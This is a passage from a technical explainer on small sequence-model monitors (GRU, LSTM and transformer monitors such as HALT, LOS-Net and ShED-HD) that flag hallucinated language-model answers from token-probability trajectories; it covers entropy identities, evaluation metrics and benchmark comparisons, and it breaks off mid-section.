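# Sequence models that monitor language-model output through token probabilities

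## Token probabilities as a time series, and the models that read them

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. Readers usually see only the text. The probabilities, one set per token of text, form a second record of the answer called the token-probability trajectory.

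Language models also hallucinate: they produce output that is false, that its source does not support, or that contains faulty reasoning. Low token probabilities are a warning sign that takes little compute to obtain, since a model often spreads probability over many candidates where its training provides little relevant information. Since 2025 several groups have trained monitors, small separate networks that take in the trajectory of token probabilities and return one score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) describes a monitor with about five million parameters, compared with eight billion in the model it monitors.

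### From one distribution to a matrix

The next-token distribution gives the probability of each candidate token, based on the prompt and everything written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks towards zero within a few dozen tokens. Researchers therefore work with log-probabilities, which they add instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 becomes 0, 0.6 becomes −0.51, and 0.0096 becomes −4.65.

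A log-probability describes only the token that ended up in the text. Token entropy describes the whole distribution at that step:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as more continuations become plausible. A third measurement, the margin, is the gap between the two most likely tokens.

Entropy and margin can disagree about which model is more certain. Suppose one model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 0.6, Sydney at 0.3 and Melbourne at 0.1, while another also gives Canberra 0.6 but spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over forty tokens. The log-probability of "Canberra" is −0.51 in both cases. The second model is less certain by entropy (2.15 against 0.90) but more certain by margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities (0.59 against 0.30).

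Hosted services rarely return the full distribution over a vocabulary, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens or more. Most return only the top-K log-probabilities, those of the K most likely tokens, or none at all. A K of 20 loses little of the distribution. Shapiro and colleagues measured twelve models and found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability, while the single most likely token held only 57% to 65%. Entropy computed on the top 20, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, is therefore close to the entropy of the full distribution.

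Access to token probabilities varies between models. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, shows a working request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for such settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the refusal that users of the GPT-5 series can expect, which says that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them from GPT-5.1 by setting its reasoning effort to none, which gives up the reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record whatever token probabilities they like.

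The top-K values for each token in a response of T tokens form a matrix with T rows and K columns. HALT uses 20 columns. The first holds the log-probability of the token in the text, and the other nineteen hold those of the alternatives in descending order, so a 150-token answer becomes 3,000 numbers. The matrix contains no words, so a monitor that reads only the matrix cannot identify the answer's topic. The rows follow the order of the tokens in the text, which makes the matrix a time series, like hourly readings from twenty instruments.

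### Whose text the model scores, and who decides it is wrong

There are two ways to fill the matrix. In free generation, software records the probabilities while the model writes its own answer. In teacher forcing, it feeds an existing text through the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If the text is the model's own answer to the same prompt, the two methods give essentially the same numbers. If somebody else wrote the text, a low probability shows only that the text is unlikely under the scoring model, not that the writer was unsure.

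Teacher forcing is popular because it lets researchers reuse labelled text datasets from many sources, but it produces a somewhat different kind of trajectory. When a model always writes its most likely token, every token has rank one, whereas in Shapiro and colleagues' teacher-forced data the average rank was 2.13 and about 2% of tokens fell outside the top 19.

Training and testing a monitor also require a label for each answer, and labelling methods vary widely. Some datasets include human judgements. Others score the answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, often using ROUGE-L, and count it as wrong if the score is below a cut-off. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.3. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, and also reports results that count an answer as correct if its sentence embedding, a numerical summary of meaning, is at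 least 0.9 similar to that of a reference answer. A third approach is to have another language model judge the answer.

The rule used to label answers as right or wrong can greatly change a detector's measured performance. *The Illusion of Progress* scored Mistral-7B's answers to real search queries using perplexity, which is computed from the average token log-probability. Perplexity reached an AUROC (a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.852 under word-overlap labels but 0.584 under labels from a model judge. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, the figures were 0.709 and 0.700, so the inflation varies by model. In a sample of 200 answers that deliberately included cases where the two rules conflicted, human annotators confirmed 73.6% of the answers the judge marked as wrong, against 40.1% for word overlap. Word overlap is less reliable partly because a long correct answer shares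 a smaller proportion of its words with a short reference.

Papers also differ in how they label refusals such as "I don't know", which are neither correct nor fabricated answers. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, exclude them. Detectors that behave identically could therefore get different scores under these three schemes if the model refuses often. For reasoning tasks, Shapiro and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if any step of the reasoning is wrong, even if the final answer is right.

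### How to read AUROC and macro-F1

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rate correct answers as riskier than wrong ones. AUROC needs no threshold, and it does not change merely because wrong answers become more common.

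F1 needs a threshold because it is calculated from yes-or-no decisions. For the class "wrong", precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean. On a test set where 80 of 100 answers are wrong, a useless monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for both classes, is only 0.44 because the monitor scores zero on the "correct" class.

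Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, but its macro-F1 depends on how the guesses are made. On Shapiro and colleagues' pooled test set, always giving the same verdict yields a macro-F1 of 0.327, while random verdicts in proportion to the classes yield 0.507. A badly placed threshold can also produce a low macro-F1, even when the underlying score ranks answers tolerably well. In their tests on RAGTruth, a collection of answers with human labels, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.63 and a macro-F1 of 0.26.

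### The simple scores that came first

Long before anyone trained a network on trajectories, researchers boiled each one down to a single number. The obvious candidate is the mean log-probability. Perplexity is the same quantity in other clothes:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Some papers, including *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), omit the exponential but keep the name. This changes the values but not the ranking of answers, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

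The main alternative is the minimum, which scores an answer by its least likely token. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) defines both scores for single sentences, along with the mean and maximum of token entropy. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2023), Varshney, Yao and colleagues used low confidence to choose which passages to check while GPT-3.5 was writing articles. Their system repaired the passages that failed before it continued writing, which cut the hallucination rate from 47.5% to 14.5%. That reduction came from the whole procedure, including the checking, and not from the probabilities alone.

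The mean dilutes a short error in a long, confident answer. The minimum avoids this problem, but any one odd token can lower it, even a correct one such as a rare surname. In preliminary tests on single factual claims, *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that maximum token entropy worked noticeably better than the average, which fits the idea that errors are local. Qiao and colleagues got mixed results. For Llama-2-7B on trivia questions, the minimum and perplexity tied at an AUROC of about 0.82. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the minimum reached 0.75, while perplexity scored 0.39, worse than guessing. On RAGTruth, both fell below 0.5.

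Their own remedy averages the probabilities of each pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest average. It scored 0.84 on SQuAD but only 0.59 on RAGTruth. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) uses a single position, the first token of the answer that carries content. On two sets of short factual questions, the top-K entropy at that position did as well as sampling ten further answers and checking whether they agreed. Neither method works well on every kind of task, and nor does perplexity. Li and colleagues tested perplexity on four models across many kinds of task, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.51 on science problems to 0.83 on calls to software tools.

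A natural next step is to let a classifier combine several summaries. Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, did so with four numbers per text:

- the lowest token probability;
- the average token probability;
- the largest gap, at any step, between the scoring model's favourite token and the token in the text;
- the smallest gap, at any step, between the most and least likely tokens in the vocabulary.

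The last is easy to mistake for the margin. Since the least likely token has a probability near zero, it is in effect the height of the favourite at the step where the favourite was weakest. (The paper's prose describes this feature as a maximum, while its formula takes a minimum.)

Quevedo and colleagues obtained the probabilities by teacher forcing, usually through a different model from the one that wrote the text. They fed the four numbers to a logistic regression, which maps a weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and to a small neural network with two hidden layers. They trained on a tenth of HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones, and tested on the rest. The network reached 98% accuracy on summaries and 95% on question answering with the best scoring models. When they removed the source document and the question and scored only the answer, accuracy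 rose slightly, to 99% and 96%.

That should be impossible for a method that checks a summary against its source. Quevedo and colleagues suspect the cause is a statistical pattern in how HaluEval's creators generated the wrong answers, and other results support this. On knowledge-grounded dialogue, the best accuracy was 66%. On True-False, a set of plain statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies, accuracy ranged from 38% to 57%, compared with 69% to 92% for a classifier that used the model's internal activations. The high HaluEval scores are therefore weak evidence that four probability features can detect falsehood.

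All four features are order-free statistics. Shuffle the tokens' values and every one of them stays the same.

### What a recurrent network computes

A recurrent network keeps the order by reading one row at a time. It carries a memory, a list of numbers $h$, and at each step it combines the new row $x_t$ with the memory from the step before. In the plainest version, the RNN, every step overwrites the whole memory, and traces of early rows tend to fade. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, adds learned control over how much to overwrite:

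$$z_t=\sigma(W_z x_t+U_z h_{t-1}),\qquad r_t=\sigma(W_r x_t+U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde h_t=\tanh\big(W x_t+U(r_t\odot h_{t-1})\big),\qquad h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and training sets the weights $W$ and $U$. The formulas omit constant terms. The network first computes a candidate memory, $\tilde h_t$, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old memory goes into it. The update gate $z_t$ then controls how the old memory and the candidate are combined. Where $z_t$ is near 0, the old memory stays almost unchanged, so a dip in confidence at token 5 can still affect the memory at token 200. The LSTM works similarly but has a separate long-term store and three gates, which control what it erases, what it writes and what it passes on.

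A one-way network reads the token probabilities in order, so its state at each token reflects only that token and the ones before it. A bidirectional network adds a second pass from the end to the beginning and combines the two states at each token. This helps if a name has high probability and only the low probabilities in the next sentence suggest that it may be wrong. The second pass can't start until the answer is finished.

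The network now has one memory per token, and the monitor pools these memories to produce one score. The simplest methods average the memories over all steps or take the largest value of each entry. HALT averages only the 15% of steps with the largest-magnitude memories, on the theory that signs of error are concentrated in a few places. A final weighted sum turns the pooled memory into a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts every weight to bring that number closer to the labels. Some monitors use a transformer instead of this kind of network. A transformer compares all steps at once and gets their order only from position codes added to the input.

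### Three answers of ten tokens

An example shows what each kind of monitoring method can distinguish. Answer A has ten tokens, each with probability 0.6. In Answer B, the second token has a probability of about 0.0096 and the other nine have 0.95. Answer C has the same values as B, except that the low one comes ninth.

A drastically simplified GRU can serve as an example of the order-sensitive model. Its memory is a single number that starts at zero. At each step, the new memory is 80% of the old memory plus 20% of the new token's negative log-probability.

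| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Perplexity | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Minimum probability | 0.60 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
| Average probability | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Lowest average of two neighbours | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Final memory, reading forwards | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Final memory, reading backwards | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The mean log-probability and perplexity do not distinguish A from B, although A's token probabilities are somewhat low throughout and B's are high except at one token. The minimum is lower for B, which makes A look like the safer answer, but the average of the raw probabilities, one of Quevedo and colleagues' features, makes B look safer.

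No combination of order-free statistics can separate B from C. The neighbouring-pair score uses adjacency but also fails, because the low-probability token sits between two confident ones in both answers. The running memory succeeds because B's dip has decayed for eight steps by the end of the answer, and C's for only one. Reading the answers backwards swaps the memory's values for B and C.

A trained GRU would learn its own rates of forgetting and vary them from step to step. The arithmetic alone is no reason to suspect C of an error more than B. The GRU would learn to treat one as more suspect than the other only if late and early dips in its training data accompanied errors at different rates.

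## What a sequence of probabilities can reveal in theory

Answers B and C in the ten-token example contain the same values and differ only in where the low one falls. A monitor that distinguishes them must therefore also use either each value's position in the answer or the order of the values relative to one another.

### Values, positions and order

Order-free statistics such as the mean and the minimum depend only on the set of values. A score uses positions if it treats a low probability at token 2 differently from one at token 9. It uses order if it depends on relations between tokens, such as two low probabilities in a row, wherever in the answer they occur. The positions of the values determine their order, so the two kinds of score differ only in what they compute from the same data.

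A simple score can use positions by giving each one its own weight and adding up the weighted log-probabilities, but it can't detect whether low probabilities are adjacent. Suppose four ten-token answers have identical probabilities except for two equally low ones, or dips, which fall at tokens 2 and 3, 7 and 8, 2 and 7, or 3 and 8. Let a dip at token $t$ add $a_t$ to the score. Across the two answers with adjacent dips, the dips add a total of $a_2+a_3+a_7+a_8$, and the total is the same for the two with separated dips, so no choice of weights can score both adjacent cases above both separated ones. A recurrent network can, because its memory of one dip can change its response to the next. Shuffling destroys both positions and order, so a monitor that gets worse on shuffled answers may have been using either.

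*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses all three. It scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens. One feature, average entropy, depends only on the values in a window, while another measures the size of local rises and falls in entropy and so depends on their order. The monitor calibrates for position by comparing each window's score only with reference scores from the same stretch of other answers. If 4 of 99 reference windows score at least as high, the window gets a tail probability of (1 + 4)/(99 + 1), or 5%. Without matching by position, a score that drifts upwards in every long answer would set off alarms just because the answer was long.

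### Log-probability plus entropy averages zero

The same paper derives an identity that connects two of the measurements in a trajectory. Let $p_t$ be the next-token distribution at step $t$, $H_t$ its entropy, and $\ell_t$ the log-probability of the token that the software samples from it. Each token $v$ comes up with probability $p_t(v)$ and then contributes $\log p_t(v)$, so, given the text so far,

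$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_t]=\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)=-H_t .$$

The sum $D_t=\ell_t+H_t$ therefore has an expected value of zero at every step. A distribution over three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Sampled token | Probability | Log-probability | D | Probability × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
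| Second | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.81 | −0.16 |
| Third | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.50 | −0.15 |

The last column adds up to zero, but any single D is noisy. Its standard deviation here is 0.70 nats, almost as large as the entropy.

The noise averages out over a long answer. If every step had this distribution, the gap between the mean log-probability and minus the mean entropy would have a standard deviation of 0.22 over ten tokens and 0.07 over a hundred. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove more generally that the log-perplexity of a long text converges to the average entropy of its token distributions, provided the model generated the text itself. In their tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy, even though some of the longest texts were repetitive and ungrammatical.

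When a model generates freely, mean log-probability is nearly the negative of mean token entropy, at least in long answers, so a monitor gains little from using both averages.

Ettifouri and colleagues call the identity "not a health signal". Their example is a model stuck in a confident loop, where each repeated token has a probability near 1, so the log-probability, the entropy and D are all near zero. More generally, D averages zero whether a model is nearly always right or wrong nine times in ten.

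D can still help to detect errors, even though it averages zero over all the tokens that the software might have sampled. Suppose that in the example the first token begins the right answer and the other two lead to wrong ones. Right answers then have a D of +0.45 and wrong ones average −1.04, so D separates them clearly. If the second token is the right one instead, right answers have a D of −0.81 and wrong ones average +0.20. So a low D indicates an error only where the model's most probable token tends to be correct.

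The identity also limits where order could matter. Each log-probability is minus the entropy plus D, and the next D averages zero whatever text precedes it, so any predictable trend in the log-probabilities must come from the entropies. An unlikely token can still change what follows, for instance by leading into a passage where every token has high entropy, and a monitor that knows the order could pick up that pattern. Linking the pattern to mistakes requires a further assumption, such as that sound reasoning accumulates information about the answer.

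### When the tokens come from somewhere else

The derivation uses $p_t$ twice, once to pick the token and once to score it. If the token comes from another distribution $q_t$, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[D_t]=H_t+\sum_v q_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

which can be positive or negative. Sampling temperature is a common cause. A temperature $\tau$ raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a low temperature favours likely tokens and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The table keeps the original distribution for scoring and changes only how the token is picked.

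| How the token is picked | Chances of the three tokens | Average log-probability | Average D |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's distribution | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | −0.49 | +0.32 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | −1.09 | −0.29 |
| Always the most likely token | 1, 0, 0 | −0.36 | +0.45 |
| A writer with the opposite preferences | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | −1.97 | −1.17 |

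The identity holds again if the software computes both the log-probability and the entropy from the distribution after the temperature change. If a model always writes its most likely token, D is never negative. The log-probability of the chosen token is then simply the highest in the distribution and doesn't reflect any random draw.

Teacher forcing on text the model didn't write resembles the last row of the table, although the sign of D depends on the text. Mudireddy and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to score an excerpt from a recent *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by ChatGPT o1 Pro. The log-perplexity of both was several standard deviations above the average entropy, so D was negative. D was positive for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, whose log-perplexity was several standard deviations below the average entropy. Llama had evidently memorised these excerpts,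 since its average entropy on the *Alice* excerpt was 0.11 bits per token, compared with about 1.16 bits for the three-token example.

On teacher-forced text, then, D measures how well the text fits the scoring model. That fit depends on who wrote the text and whether the model saw it in training. If the correct answers in a dataset come from one writer and the wrong ones from another, a monitor trained on them can do well by recognising the writer. Something similar may explain the near-perfect scores that Quevedo and colleagues got on HaluEval without giving the scoring model the source document.

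### Simple scores as gated sums

The identity concerns two measurements at one step, whereas a monitor has to turn a whole trajectory into one score. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, give a common form for many of the simple scores that do this. They use it to analyse LOS-Net, their transformer monitor with about a million parameters. A gated scoring function adds up a weight $g_t$ for each token, but only for tokens whose confidence value $\kappa_t$ reaches a threshold $c$:

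$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\cdot\mathbf{1}[\kappa_t\ge c].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The name "confidence" is loose, since several scores set $\kappa_t$ to the negative of the token's probability to keep only the least likely tokens.

Min-K% is one of these. Researchers designed it to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, and it averages the log-probabilities of the K% least likely tokens. (This K is a percentage and has nothing to do with the K in top-K.) Here is how three scores fit the form, for an answer of five tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95:

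| Score | Confidence value | Threshold | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 1 for every token | 0 | probability ÷ 5 | 0.71 |
| Minimum probability | minus the probability | −0.3 | probability | 0.30 |
| Min-K% with K = 40 | minus the probability | −0.6 | log-probability ÷ 2 | −0.86 |

The mean includes every token, the minimum includes only the second, and Min-K% includes the second and fourth. The thresholds for the minimum and Min-K% depend on the answer because they are its lowest and second-lowest probabilities with the sign reversed. None of the three scores depends on the order of the tokens.

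A variant called Min-K%++ takes each log-probability, subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the lowest K% of the results. When the average is weighted by the model's probabilities, it equals the negative entropy, so the subtraction gives exactly the D of the zero-mean identity. This suits a method for detecting training data, because D moves away from zero when the text comes from outside the model.

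In its general form, gated scoring puts no real restriction on what a monitor can compute, because both the weights and the gates may depend on the entire trajectory, including the order of its rows. Any score $f$ can be written this way by letting every token through and giving each one the weight $f/T$, so that the sum is $f$. The form is still useful for describing existing methods.

### What the LOS-Net theorem proves

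Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that LOS-Net, with suitable parameters, can approximate any gated scoring function that meets mild mathematical conditions to within any error greater than zero. The result assumes a fixed maximum answer length, a fixed vocabulary size, and inputs from a compact set. Probabilities automatically satisfy the last condition because they lie between 0 and 1.

The error here is the $L_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute difference over all inputs, so it can be small even if the errors in small regions are large. The theorem does not extend to the worst-case error, because gated scores jump when a token crosses the threshold and a continuous network can't reproduce a jump exactly. The $L_1$ distance also gives no extra weight to the trajectories that language models produce.

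The proof first replaces the gated score with a continuous function that is close to it almost everywhere. It then uses a theorem by Yun and colleagues that transformers with position codes can approximate any continuous function on a compact set. The proof sets K, the number of probabilities that LOS-Net receives per token, to the size of the full vocabulary, and it puts no limit on the size of the network. In their experiments, Bar-Shalom and colleagues mostly used a K of 1,000 and networks of one or two layers. The theorem does not guarantee that networks this small can approximate the score.

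Even a guarantee for the exact network would not establish what it learns. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled answers. If the lowest few probabilities are enough for that, a transformer with position codes may learn a score that ignores order. LOS-Net outperformed the simple scores in its developers' tests, but it also received the probabilities of the alternative tokens at each step, which those scores lacked, so its better results alone are not evidence that it used order.

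### What sorting removes

Like HALT, LOS-Net sorts the probabilities at each step from highest to lowest and discards the tokens they belong to. The steps stay in the order of the text. A sorted list of fixed length is practical because a vocabulary can contain up to a million tokens and vocabularies differ between models. It lets one monitor accept output from many models.

Sorting the probabilities preserves their entropy, the margin and the top probability, except for any information lost by keeping only the top K. Sorting does lose the rank of the token that appears in the text, so HALT and LOS-Net each supply information about that token separately. HALT puts it in its first column, and LOS-Net uses a learned encoding based on the token's probability and rank.

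Sorting the probabilities permanently removes the identity of the alternatives. In the earlier example, a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 0.6, Sydney at 0.3 and Melbourne at 0.1. Another model might give Canberra 0.6, "the" 0.3 and "located" 0.1. The first model's uncertainty is about the fact and the second's is only about the wording, yet their sorted rows are identical. Sorting also hides whether the same alternative recurs. If Sydney is the runner-up in three successive sentences, the monitor receives three second-place probabilities with nothing to show that they belong to the same word. Bar-Shalom and colleagues list this loss of word alignment among the limitations of their method.

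A model may also spread its probability across several answers to a question, either because it doesn't know the answer or because more than one is acceptable. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty measures do not distinguish the two cases, even when combined, and that a separate classifier for ambiguous questions improves error prediction.

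Models also learn spread-out distributions least accurately. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows this with theory and with synthetic tasks whose true probabilities were known, and reports signs of the same effect in models trained on real text. High entropy may therefore partly reflect a poorly learned distribution. The zero-mean identity doesn't reveal this inaccuracy, because it involves only the model's own distribution and holds however inaccurate that distribution is.

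### The limit from confident errors

A monitor's score depends only on the trajectory. If wrong answers produce the same trajectories as right ones, with the same frequencies, then every monitor has an AUROC of 0.5 at telling them apart, regardless of how many layers it has or how much data it was trained on.

Usually only some of the errors will be like this. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers have trajectories that match those of correct answers, and a perfect monitor catches all the rest. Each error in the matching group beats a random correct answer half the time, so

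$$\text{AUROC}\le(1-\alpha)+\frac{\alpha}{2}=1-\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

If a fifth of the errors match, the ceiling is 0.9. If two fifths do, it is 0.8.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes confidently even though it knows the answer. They began with trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one using its most likely tokens and five using random sampling. They then asked the same questions within different prompts. One prompt was written in the voice of a child with a school project, and another described two students taking a test and included a few spelling mistakes. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly.

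The group used three measures to decide which wrong answers were confident: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as confident.

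These errors were partly systematic. With Mistral-7B on one set of questions, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 28%, against about 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made the model more confident in its errors. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B, the largest model tested, was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

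Using the 10% to 40% as $\alpha$ in the formula would overstate the limit, because an error above a threshold may still look different from a correct answer. Simhi and colleagues found that correct answers were still more confident overall, wherever they set the threshold. Two of their three measures also use only the first answer token, and later tokens in a full trajectory might contain a clue. On the other hand, they deliberately excluded cases where the model had learned something false, which may produce equally confident errors. The share of errors that no trajectory monitor could catch is therefore unknown.

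Monitors that read a model's internal activations have more information than those that read only token probabilities. In *HACK*, a follow-up study, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put the share of confident errors at 9% to 43%. They trained a classifier on activations specifically for these errors, and it beat general-purpose methods by only 1% to 5%. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide hallucinations into two classes and find that in one of them the hidden states (internal activations) largely overlap with those of factual answers. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from its final hidden state, so the probabilities can't contain a distinction that this state lacks.

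Entropy is low both when a model is stuck in a confident loop and when it is making steady progress through an easy calculation. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore have their monitor also count repeated phrases of six to eight tokens. This requires the text, which a pure trajectory monitor doesn't receive.

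## Benchmark tests of trained monitors

Trained monitors have scored best on short answers to a single kind of question. LOS-Net, the transformer monitor, reached AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.95 on such answers, while a monitor that used summaries of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.64 on long reasoning traces. The tests used different language models, labels and baselines, so comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

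### Short answers and one measurement per token

Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Shed-Hd*) built ShED-HD, a monitor for devices with little computing power. Its only input is the entropy over the 100 most likely tokens at each of the first 64 positions in an answer. A small layer expands each entropy into 64 numbers. Two LSTM layers then process the series in both directions, with a memory of 128 numbers each way. An attention layer gives each position a learned weight and sums the weighted memories, and a few further layers turn the sum into probabilities for "truth" and "hallucination". The monitor has 652,355 parameters, about nine tenths of them in the LSTM.

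For the test, Llama 3.2 1B answered biomedical questions from BioASQ, trivia questions from TriviaQA and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, each in one brief sentence. GPT-4o marked an answer as a hallucination if its meaning matched none of the reference answers. Between 58% and 67% of the test answers were wrong.

Vathul and colleagues compared ShED-HD with three methods that need more access to the language model or more computation. An accuracy probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from one of the model's hidden states near the end of the answer. A semantic entropy probe uses the same hidden state to predict how much the model's answers would vary in meaning. Semantic entropy measures that variation directly, here from ten sampled answers. The table gives macro-F1 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. The last row is calculated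 from the share of wrong answers.

| Method | Input | BioASQ | TriviaQA | Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShED-HD | Token entropies | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.681 |
| Accuracy probe | Hidden state | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.698 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden state | 0.605 | 0.645 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.607 | 0.732 | 0.684 |
| Flagging every answer | None | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

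ShED-HD and the accuracy probe never differ by more than 0.02, and the paper gives no error bars, so it is fair to treat them as tied. ShED-HD is still useful for anyone who has token probabilities but no access to hidden states. Semantic entropy does clearly better than both on TriviaQA and clearly worse on BioASQ. It gives one score per question, so it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

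The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, the plain average of the same entropies. Without it, nobody can tell how much the LSTM contributed.

### An order-free rival

In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) tested that average on other language models. They call it the entropy production rate (EPR) and compute it from the top 15 probabilities at each step.

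Their trained version, WEPR, splits the entropy by rank. If $p_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest probability at step $t$, that rank contributes $s_{k,t}=-p_t^{(k)}\log_2 p_t^{(k)}$ bits. In the example where a model gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, the contributions are 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33 bits. For each rank, WEPR takes the average contribution over the answer and the largest single contribution, and a logistic regression weights them:

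$$\text{WEPR}=\beta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{15}\beta_k\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_{k,t}+\sum_{k=1}^{15}\gamma_k\,\max_t s_{k,t}.$$

The averages capture overall uncertainty, and the maxima capture isolated spikes. Neither depends on token order, so WEPR doesn't either. It has 31 learned weights.

Moslonka and colleagues had four models answer TriviaQA questions, and a Gemma 3 model judged their answers against the reference answers. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 95.7% of 1,333 cases. The table lists AUROCs, including those for the probability features of Quevedo and colleagues and for SelfCheckGPT, which compared each answer with ten further samples.

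| Language model | SelfCheckGPT | EPR | Quevedo and colleagues | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.787 | 0.820 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.701 | 0.754 | 0.790 | 0.841 |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.838 | 0.854 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.858 |

The untrained average reaches 0.75 to 0.81, and training adds four to nine points. With Falcon, the gain from adding more ranks levelled off at around eight to ten. A sequence model is needed for short factual answers only if it beats figures like these on the same answers. The papers on ShED-HD, LOS-Net and HALT don't use WEPR as a baseline.

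Neither ShED-HD nor WEPR receives the probability of the token that ended up in the text. If the software draws Melbourne, which has a probability of 0.1, the entropy at that step is the same as if it had drawn Canberra. Such a monitor could detect the unlucky draw only through its effect on the entropies of other tokens.

Moslonka and colleagues also report that WEPR can raise false alarms when a model is uncertain about wording rather than facts, especially at the start of an answer. Unlike an order-free score, ShED-HD can treat opening tokens differently from later ones, and its attention weights were highest for early tokens. Vathul and colleagues take this as a sign that markers of hallucination appear early. The weights alone don't establish this, because the monitor could also be using early tokens to correct for ordinary uncertainty about wording.

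### LOS-Net on three kinds of question

LOS-Net does receive the probability of the token in the text, as part of its rank encoding:

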